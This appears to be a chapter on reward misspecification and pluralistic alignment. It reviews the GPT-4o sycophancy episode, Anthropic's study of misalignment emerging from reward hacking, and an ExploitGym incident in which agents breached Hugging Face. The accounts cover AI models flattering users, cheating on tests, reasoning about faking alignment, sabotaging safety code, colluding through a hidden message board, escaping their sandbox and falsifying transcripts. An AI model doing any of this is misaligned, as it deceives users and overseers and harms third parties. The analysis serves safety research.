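OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account on 2 May. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

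Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In a hypothetical example, the primary signal scores a candid answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' approval scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has 30% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, 0.85 to 0.69. If it has 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.70. Two changes that each shift 30% of the weight to approval would therefore pass when tested separately, but together they would favor the flattering answer.

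OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, found no serious problem. In A/B tests, which try a new version on a small number of users, people seemed to like it. But those tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward used. They were a poor check on that reward because a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them.

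Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour. It trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users.

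Of the four simplifying assumptions, the noisy-choice assumption explains this failure best. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about an answer when she read it. If people consistently enjoy agreement more than they would on reflection, millions more votes won't correct the error. The shared-reward assumption may have contributed. OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality couldn't suit them all. But training a separate reward on each user's thumbs-ups could have made the flattery worse.

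This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to confirm it from the published evidence. The company called it an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change while keeping the others. Withdrawing the update ended the failure, but it reversed all the changes at once and so didn't identify the cause. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would have been a more informative test. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

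OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good, and it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Sycophancy tests address the gap directly because they measure something users' approval doesn't. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy than an immediate reaction, but it is still imperfect because a person can remain satisfied with an adviser who never contradicts her.

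### Cheating that spread beyond the code

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat was to make the program exit with a success signal before the tests could fail.

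The reward depended on passing the tests. The model learned the cheats, as the researchers expected. They were more surprised that other misbehaviour increased at about the same point in training. When they asked the model about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half its responses. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. None of the coding tasks had rewarded either behaviour.

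After standard safety training, which used RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in tests that resembled a chat but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. A developer who used only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

The researchers found three effective remedies: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last, which they called inoculation prompting, changed only one line of the instructions. With this change, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

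A theory of omitted attributes can predict the cheating but not the sabotage. The reward covered whether the tests passed but omitted whether the code worked, so an engineer could foresee programs that passed without working. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an omitted attribute falls because it competes with the rewarded attributes for limited resources. Sabotaging a safety project didn't help the AI pass its coding tests, so there was no such trade-off.

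Inoculation prompting is even harder for the theory to explain. The reward still omitted the same attributes, and the model still optimised hard, exploiting the reward almost every time. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect less damage elsewhere. The difference was what the instructions implied about cheating.

The researchers suggest that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct. Rewarding it for cheating would then strengthen those too, unless the instructions had made cheating legitimate. This fits Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to it. On this explanation, the reward scored the code wrongly, and the model also generalised badly from it, in a way that no description of the reward would reveal.

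In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues offer a different account of how cheating spreads. They propose that a model learns to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and that this strategy carries over to other settings. This may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it, because the model trained with inoculation prompting also learned to exploit its evaluator, yet misbehaved much less elsewhere.

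The evidence about cause is stronger here than for the GPT-4o update, because the researchers could change the instructions and compare the results. But they had taught the model the cheats and selected vulnerable tasks, so their figures aren't estimates of how often the problem arises in ordinary training runs. The work also came from the company whose training it examined.

### Agents that broke out of a test

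In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skills. In each task, an agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents' environments from the internet and from one another, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

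Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the second, two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software repository, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

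The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI wrote that they wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, the same explanation Fortune (2026) had reported in July. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Its evidence was the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. An AI system classified the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time.

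| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| A request from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. The system judged that the main reason was the scorer for about 60% of them, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR cautioned that these motives were often hard to separate and that its staff had not checked the classifications closely. The evidence favours METR's explanation over OpenAI's but does not rule out a mixture of the two.

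Within hours, the agents found a way to generate correct flags without solving the tasks. They didn't simply submit them, because they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags, without trying to fool the scorer.

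An engineer who knew the real scoring rule and assumed that the agents would maximise their scores under it would have predicted a quick and harmless fraud. Instead, the agents worked to satisfy a stricter scorer that didn't exist. Predicting what capable agents will do may therefore require knowing how they expect to be judged as well as how they will be judged.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the others information, so they weren't acting only for their own scores either. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they extended this habit to unofficial channels. An OpenAI researcher suggested something similar to METR, but investigating it was outside the agreed scope.

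### What training had rewarded

The ExploitGym instructions allowed agents to use only the specified weakness, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. A few limited their actions for ethical reasons, but most carried on. A missing or misunderstood restriction therefore can't explain the failure.

An omitted attribute better explains earlier events. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that some tasks had rewarded results the agent had obtained improperly. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. It gained access to the hidden copy, submitted it as its own work and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of more of the system than the task allowed, changed the time and also received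 a reward.

These rewards were automatic checks that simplified what the designers wanted by measuring only the result, not the method. The simplification didn't come from labelers misjudging answers or from merging conflicting preferences. According to OpenAI, cheating and probing of the surrounding systems became more common during training that contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

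Impossible tasks seem to have turned this tendency into an attack. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs couldn't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. It also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. Agents probably worked longer on unsolvable tasks, so the figures don't separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of extra time.

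This resembles the Anthropic experiment in that rewarded cheating came before more serious misconduct. But METR found that the agents tried to deceive automated checks far more often than they tried to deceive people, and that most of their actions still served the test in some way. That looks more like a habit of working around obstacles than the broad misbehaviour Anthropic observed. Neither OpenAI nor METR reported an experiment showing that the rewarded cheating caused the attack.

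### How confident the investigators were

METR had strong evidence about the scale of the incident. It had the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which it estimated covered more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the period it studied. It was less sure about motives. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR found that the model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

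The agents had also falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used its models for free. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, but METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

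METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and METR couldn't run new tests on the research model, so no one has independently confirmed OpenAI's claims about training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover whether developers can trace misconduct to particular training runs and whether their planned remedies address its causes.

After the incident, OpenAI found in an experiment that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the standing instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT. The company described similar results with its coding product as preliminary. If these results hold up, the setting in which a model runs strongly affects whether it misbehaves, but they don't show where the tendency came from.

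### Warnings without a response

OpenAI's own chronology makes it hard to accept its description of the incident as an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and investigators traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

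On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down the shared repository. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The company took that copy of the repository offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had no test for the behaviour that went wrong in the GPT-4o case, whereas here its monitoring had detected the behaviour but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents hadn't understood the significance of the message board.

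A simplified reward may explain why the agents were inclined to cheat, but weak security better explains how they reached another company. They shared a repository and, until early July, a password for it. The repository also had flaws that nobody had yet discovered. Stronger isolation could have contained the agents without any change to their training. A better reward might have made them less likely to attack, but it would not have changed the advice on 27 June to let the evaluation continue.

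## Do pluralistic value models make failures easier to see?

A pluralistic value model keeps several values, or several people's values, separate instead of merging them into one score. OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update on several reward signals, but the training combined them into a single score, which can rise while an important component falls. An engineer who tracked candour and users' approval separately might have seen candour fall as approval rose. This helps only if the model includes candour and she can measure it. Tracking more values also takes more data, and someone still has to decide what the system does when they conflict.

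Values can conflict within one person or between people. The robot's owner wants her house both clean and quiet, and she can decide for herself how much noise to put up with. If she wants the robot in the kitchen and her husband wants it in the attic, someone has to decide whose wish counts. An engineer needs separate judgements of cleanliness and quiet to detect the first conflict, and needs to know who gave each answer to detect the second. If the data include neither, the two conflicts look alike, as they did in Siththaranjan and colleagues' mixed labels.

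*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) proposes a scheme for diagnosing failures in which a failure may have its cause in the system's objective, in what people can find out about the system, or in a conflict between principals, a term from economics for the people on whose behalf an agent acts. Predictive policing has all three problems. The software treats past arrests as a measure of crime, so it sends more police to neighbourhoods that were already heavily policed, and the residents have the least power to correct it. On LaCroix's account, a system can serve one principal well and another badly, so a report of a failure should name the people the system failed. Engineers can use the scheme to decide where to look, but the argument is conceptual and doesn't show that they would find more failures by using it.

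### Three ways to answer one question

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three possible goals for a pluralistic system. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether it is all right to read her teenage daughter's messages, and that in a survey on the question, 50% of people say only if the parent suspects danger, 30% say yes, and 20% say never.

| Target | What the chatbot does | What would count as a failure |
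|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism: show the range of reasonable answers | Sets out all three views in one reply, with the reasons for each | It leaves out a reasonable view |
| Steerable pluralism: take a chosen view when asked | Advises against it when the parent asks for the view of someone who puts privacy first | The advice stays the same, or misrepresents that view |
| Distributional pluralism: match a population | Gives each answer as often as people in the survey did | The shares differ from the survey's |

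A chatbot that always replies "only if you suspect danger" fails on the first and third targets because it gives every parent a view that only half the population holds. It may still succeed on the second if it changes its answer on request. So an engineer can't call the reply a failure until someone has chosen a target, and that choice depends on the use. Matching the distribution makes sense for a program that simulates a survey, but a parent who wants advice would receive one view at random and might never hear of the others.

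None of the targets specifies which views should be included. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that many should not be, including some that very large numbers of people hold. They cite an estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A chatbot that matched this distribution would recommend physical punishment in about 30% of conversations about raising children.

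Kazeev and Phan want a system to meet a fixed minimum standard first. It should aim for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that standard, they welcome pluralism in matters of form, such as language and date formats, and in real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation. They would exclude a view that violates the standard, however popular it is.

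A floor of minimum standards for all users makes some failures easier to recognise. An invented medical citation is a failure for every user, so an engineer doesn't need to ask whose values it violates. Kazeev and Phan also argue that each item on their list can be checked against something other than approval. For example, developers can test accuracy by scoring a system's forecasts.

However, the floor doesn't clearly exclude their own example. They report that physical punishment in the home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a chatbot there could recommend it without lying or breaking the law. Competence would rule it out if success were measured by the child's health, but they let the user's goal determine how success is measured. They sensibly add that safety limits on lawful but harmful requests would remain, but those limits rest on a further value, the protection of third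 parties. There is a good case for putting some limits first, but a short list with an external benchmark for every item probably won't be enough.

### A weight for each value

The most direct way to build a steerable system is to score each value separately and let someone set the weights. Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) does this for two objectives, such as helpfulness and safety. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, describe how it works. Training uses pairs of answers in which one is more helpful, and for each pair it calculates

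z = (1 / w) × ( β × d − (1 − w) × m )

Here w is the weight on helpfulness, between 0 and 1. The quantity d is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the more helpful answer than that of the other answer. As in RLHF, β is the strength of the KL penalty. The value of m comes from a separate reward model trained on safety, and is how much safer the more helpful answer is than the other. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with z in place of the difference in scores.

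At the best fit, z equals the difference in helpfulness that explains the labelers' choices. Rearranging the formula then gives

β × d = w × (difference in helpfulness) + (1 − w) × (difference in safety)

Suppose the more helpful answer scores 1 point higher on helpfulness and 2 points lower on safety. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the right side is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so training makes the more helpful answer relatively more likely. With a weight of 0.5, it is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training favours the safer answer. The favoured answer changes at a weight of two thirds.

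If the system then gives an unsafe answer, the engineer can check whether the safety score was wrong or the weight was too high. A merged reward of 0.4 would fit either explanation. But MODPO still adds the values up, so no positive weights would give the gentle sweep the highest score.

MODPO also needs a separately trained model for each weight. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving one network several output layers, or heads, one for each objective. Each head scores every possible next word, and the system takes a weighted average of the scores before turning them into probabilities. A user can change the weights without retraining. For example, suppose the only candidates are "yes" and "no", and one head gives "yes" an 80% chance while another gives it 20%. With equal weights, the combined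 chance of "yes" is 50%. With a weight of 0.75 on the first head and 0.25 on the second, it is 67%.

In work on mathematics, human values and tutoring, Shen and colleagues report that changing a weight moved the chosen objective smoothly while the others stayed fairly stable. This is evidence that the objectives can be steered, but it doesn't establish that separate heads help anyone find a fault. An engineer could, however, compare the heads to see which one favoured a bad word.

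Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that keeping values separate only postpones the choice between them. A system can store the whole Pareto frontier, but it has to pick one option when it acts. Applying weights puts the values back on a single scale, picking arbitrarily hardly counts as following anyone's values, and asking a person every time would take too much of people's attention. He gives the example of a content moderation system that must balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that there is no correct set of weights.

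The objection is right about the household robot, which can't vacuum and stay switched off at the same time. A chatbot can describe several options and let the user decide, although it still has to choose which ones to describe. But postponing the choice helps with diagnosis. If a named person sets the weight as a separate step, the weight may still be wrong, but an engineer can find out who chose it and change it to see whether the failure disappears. When the balance comes from the mixture of labelers and instructions in a dataset, the engineer has no such number to change.

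### A reward for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, addresses conflicts between people when nobody has recorded who they are, a case where weights on values don't help. It starts with a guess about which people belong together, fits a reward to each group, moves people to the group whose reward best predicts their choices, and repeats the last two steps. It then trains the system to raise whichever group's reward is lowest.

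Whether this rule helps the college applicants who needed to hear about the Pell Grant depends on what counts as 0 for each group. Those applicants gain 20 from the information, while everyone else loses 1. If leaving it out counts as 0 for everyone, the worst-off group gets −1 with the information and 0 without it, so the rule leaves it out. If each group's best answer counts as 0, the worst-off group gets −1 with the information and −20 without it, so the rule includes it. Comparisons identify only differences in reward, so the data can't determine each group's zero. Whoever sets the zeros therefore decides which group is worst off, and an engineer who sees the rule fail should check that choice early.

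Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, don't try to sort people into groups. They keep a large set of candidate reward functions and improve it in rounds:

1. Put all the comparisons in a random order.
2. Take the first comparison and keep only the candidates that rank its two options correctly. If none does, keep them all.
3. Continue down the list until one candidate is left or the comparisons run out, and add a survivor to the next set.
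4. Shuffle and repeat until the next set is full, then alter its members slightly at random and start another round.

When two comparisons conflict, the one that comes first in the shuffle has priority. If 20% of the comparisons about the grant come from low-income students, one of theirs comes first in about 20% of shuffles. Roughly a fifth of the surviving candidates should rank the information first, whereas a single Bradley-Terry reward would rank it second for everyone. To serve a particular group, the system picks the candidate that best fits a few of that group's choices.

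A set of complete reward functions can also show when the same person loses repeatedly, which distributional preference learning misses. Suppose the owner values a clean kitchen and a clean pantry at 1 each and a clean attic at 0, while her husband values only the attic, at 1. A distributional model would learn an even chance of 0 or 1 for each room. It couldn't distinguish a robot that cleans the kitchen and the attic, which gives each of them 1, from a robot that cleans the kitchen and the pantry, which gives her 2 and him nothing. Separate reward functions can distinguish the two robots because they keep each person's values together. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues make this point with an abstract example. The difference matters most for agents that take many steps, since a language model's reward is usually a single score for a complete answer.

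They also repeated the jailbreak test with the same kind of language model. A standard reward model had scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts. Averaging over the Pareto-based set reduced this to 17.6%, and scoring each answer by the 10th percentile of the set reduced it to 15.0%. The best risk-averse version of distributional preference learning had reached 13.4%. If the test used the same 187 prompts, as the identical baseline figures suggest, 15.0% and 13.4% differ by three prompts. Without a cautious rule, the Pareto-based rewards did better than the distributional versions, which had done worse than the standard model. The Pareto-based rewards were about two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model.

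Like the original test, this one only scored fixed pairs of answers, so it didn't test whether anyone could use the set of rewards to find an unknown failure.

Separate rewards also need more data, and they can explain almost anything after the fact. Ouyang and colleagues had 33,000 prompts and 40 labelers, so a separate reward for each labeler would have about 825 prompts to learn from, on average. If people choose the kitchen over the attic 70% of the time, they may all prefer the kitchen but often err, or 70% may prefer the kitchen and 30% the attic, with no one erring. One answer per person isn't enough to tell which is true.

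Asking each person twice can distinguish two groups with firm preferences from a population in which each person's choices vary. If everyone chooses the kitchen with 70% probability, independently each time, they will repeat their first answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). People with firm preferences will repeat it every time. An engineer should also require a model with separate groups to predict new choices better than a pooled model.

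The Pareto-based method needs these checks because its guarantee assumes that people never make mistakes. If a careless answer comes first in a shuffle, it gets the same priority as a sincere minority view. The method can therefore treat noise as a minority view, which is the opposite of the error that a pooled reward can produce.

### Values put into words

A separate reward for each group still consists only of numbers, without the reasons behind them. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes values in words. Its dataset, ValuePrism, links about 31,000 situations to 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 proposed. For example, it lists compassion as a value that supports "stealing bread to save a starving child". A model trained on this data, Kaleido, lists the values that bear on a new situation and estimates whether each one supports or opposes the action.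 Before training, an engineer could use such a list to look for attributes that her reward leaves out. People judged the quality and coverage of the values, but nobody checked whether the list would have helped anyone predict an actual failure.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a chatbot interviews each participant about what a good reply to a difficult question should pay attention to, and summarises the answer on a card. Participants then compare cards and say whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. Where enough of them agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The values that the arrows lead to in this "moral graph" become the target for that kind of question.

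They tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including one about abortion. About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked highest. This is encouraging evidence of legitimacy, but it only measures how people felt about the process.

The moral graph records some of the reasons that, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, rankings leave out. If a chatbot told the parent to read her daughter's messages in secret, an engineer could use the graph to ask whether the chatbot had followed a value that participants ranked low for this situation, or had followed a highly ranked value, such as keeping a child safe, and applied it badly. Changing the graph would address only the first problem. But a chatbot can name a value that had nothing to do with its answer, so the engineer would have to change the value and see whether the answer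 changed too.

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, built tools for this kind of test. They first needed to measure how strongly a text expresses a value. When language models rated texts directly, one model rated a text as supporting a value and another rated it as opposing that value in 48% of cases. They therefore had models compare about 10,000 texts per value in pairs, and converted the results into scores from −10 to 10. To score a new answer, a model ranks it several times among texts with known scores.

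Ranking reduced the disagreements about sign to 29%, which is still a lot of texts for a diagnostic tool to get wrong. In a study with 25 people, the new scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for direct ratings by four models. But the scores for different values have no common scale. A 7 for privacy and a 7 for security mean only that the text is strong on each, so an engineer can't use them to decide which value should take priority.

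The researchers then told ten language models, most of them from 2025, to accept or reject particular values, weakly or strongly. Phi-4's and Claude 4 Sonnet's answers changed little, especially when the models were told to reject values such as benevolence, while Grok-4's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's changed a lot in both directions. When the researchers gave the models five values at once, the one marked "strongly values" dominated the answers, and values that the models were supposed to reject mostly just weakened. This suggests that if a developer gives a system a detailed profile of a person's values, the strongest will probably crowd out the rest, and the developer can test for that before release.

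In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used 5% of the data from public opinion surveys to build a value profile for each of 22 demographic groups, then asked three models to predict each group's most common answer to other questions. Compared with only naming the group, using profiles raised the models' average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1%, from 51.2% to 55.7% and from 56.8% to 59.1%. On some attributes, profiles made the predictions worse. These accuracies measure fit, and a model that predicts only a group's most common answer can score well without representing the minority within the group.

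### Forecasting a conflict before training

Tsoi and Dönmez tested two low-compute ways to predict, before any training, which values in a list will conflict as training objectives. The first is the conflict rate, the share of answer pairs that two objectives rank in opposite order. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on the starting model's answers, which is high when answers that score well on one objective also score well on the other.

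They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives. Four came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored the answers, and three came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored them. For each pair, they trained models with several weightings of the two objectives, and a separate reward model scored the models' answers to 400 new prompts. They trained for verbosity twice, once for longer answers and once for shorter ones.

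| Second objective | Scored by | Correlation with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 20.2% | 2 of 5 |
| Longer answers | People | −0.16 | 22.6% | Only 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | People | 0.16 | 77.4% | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16.4% | None |
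| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18.1% | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19.2% | None |

On the human data, the forecasts were accurate. Correctness and coherence improved along with helpfulness, and shorter answers were less helpful. The forecast about correctness is not very informative, though, because correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.98. They measure nearly the same thing, so separating them would show an engineer almost nothing new.

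On the GPT-4 data, high correlations suggested that the objectives would improve together, but every trained model got worse on the second objective. The length of the answers may have been the cause. Some of these models averaged about 970 words per answer, and more than 95% of their answers repeated a four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with limits on repetition, average length fell by 59%, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, and the results fitted the correlations much better. They don't claim to have isolated the cause, because the new answers also differed in wording and content.

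The conflict rate was a better warning sign here than the correlation. It was 16% to 19% for the GPT-4 data, close to the 20% for complexity, which had also caused trouble. With only eight settings, this could be chance. We can be more confident that several scores from one evaluator are not independent checks, since a single fault, repetition, lowered two scores at once and looked like a conflict between values.

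The researchers used two language models from 2023, each with 7 billion parameters, and trained each version only once. All the scores came from reward models, not people. The study is still the most direct evidence here about prediction, because the researchers made the measurements before training and then compared them with the outcome.

In a second experiment, Tsoi and Dönmez tested two substitutes for training a new model at a chosen weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness. One was the trained model with the nearest weight, and the other was a blend of the two nearest models. Compared with a model trained directly at the chosen weight, the blend came closer on average, with a combined gap of 1.14 points against 1.69, but it was far off on helpfulness at a weight of 0.9. A developer who lets users adjust the weight therefore can't assume that a setting between two safe ones will behave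 like them, and has to test the settings people will use.

### When models agree more than people do

A pluralistic model can represent a disagreement only if the data contain it. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. They encouraged controversial topics and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. In their case studies, the choice of participants affected which models ranked highest. An engineer can use such data to investigate which people a system serves badly, but the conclusions are limited because no two people rated the same item.

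*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, studied the lack of variety in language models' output. When given open-ended requests with many good answers, a model tended to repeat itself when asked again, and different models tended to produce similar answers. The researchers also collected 25 independent human judgements for each of a set of examples. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

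That last result helps with finding failures because it shows where a single score is least reliable. An engineer can collect several judgements of the same answer and treat wide disagreement as a reason to distrust the reward model's score. The similarity between models also weakens the common safeguard of checking whether several models agree. Kim and colleagues, for example, used seven language models to label the value a text expressed, and accepted a label if five agreed. If the models tend to miss the same things, their seven labels provide much less evidence than labels from seven independent people would. A chatbot that collects the range of reasonable answers from other models could also leave out an answer that they all miss.

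### Testing behaviour without choosing the values

When people disagree about the right answer, an engineer can still check whether a system's decisions make sense together. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) developed four tests of this in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. In one of their scenarios, an AI support agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer.

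- Stability: rewording the situation without changing any relevant fact shouldn't change the decision.
- Monotonicity: as the price rises, the agent may become steadily less willing to recommend the plan, but it shouldn't go back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the same prompt should nearly always lead to the same decision.
- Pareto viability: if new facts make one option better for everyone and the people in charge allow it, the agent should take it.

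They ran nine language models 10,500 times each, across this scenario and two others, one involving a chemical spill and the other a customer's question about data privacy. None of the models did well on all four tests in all three scenarios. For eight of the nine, rewording alone changed the rate of at least one decision by more than 50 percentage points, and in the worst case by 99.

The separate tests distinguished failures that a single score would have hidden. On the privacy question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the customer the details. It was perfectly decisive, but it often kept disclosing them even after the legal team said the documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 handled every clear case correctly but decided the ambiguous ones inconsistently. Libert and colleagues suggest fixing the first failure by teaching a model when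 to defer, and the second by making its decisions more consistent.

These results suggest that when a steerable chatbot gives a user advice that conflicts with the values she chose, an engineer should reword the question a few times before blaming the weights or the value profile. If the advice changes, adjusting the weights may only appear to fix the problem. The test scenarios were scripted and led to a single decision, so the figures may not apply to longer tasks. The tests also can't detect a bad policy that a system follows consistently, unless it harms everyone involved.

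Libert and colleagues present the four tests as requirements for any target, but one of them, decisiveness, conflicts with distributional pluralism. They score decisiveness as 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is how often the agent takes a given action. If 30% of a population would recommend the plan and a system recommends it at the same rate, the system scores only 0.16 out of 1, although it is doing what its designers intended. An engineer testing that system should compare its rate with the population's, and would count it as a failure if the system always or never recommended the plan.

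## How can an agent limit the harm when its model of human preferences is wrong?

Tests before release won't catch every error in an agent's objective. Designers have two main ways to limit the damage from the errors that remain. They can make the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it avoids unfamiliar risks and accepts correction, or they can limit how far it departs from ordinary behaviour to get a higher score.

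### Reading a reward in context

An engineer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, and the reward may be meaningless elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets, and doesn't think to penalise lava. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route. The paper therefore has the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the true one.

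The alternative is for the robot to work out which true rewards could have led a competent engineer to write this one. The method assumes that

P(written reward given true reward) is proportional to exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour on the test maps)

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. A true reward that strongly favoured grass would make her choice very unlikely, because the robot avoided grass on her maps. But the maps contained no lava, so every possible value of lava fits her choice equally well. The robot therefore learns a lot about grass and nothing about lava.

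Suppose the agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps, two of them on lava, and the route around the lava takes eight.

| True value of each lava square | Direct route | Route around the lava |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 26 | 2 |

If the robot considers these three values equally likely, the direct route is worth 6 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward still drives into the lava despite its uncertainty. If it instead plans for the worst case among the rewards it considers plausible, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it do, it takes the longer route.

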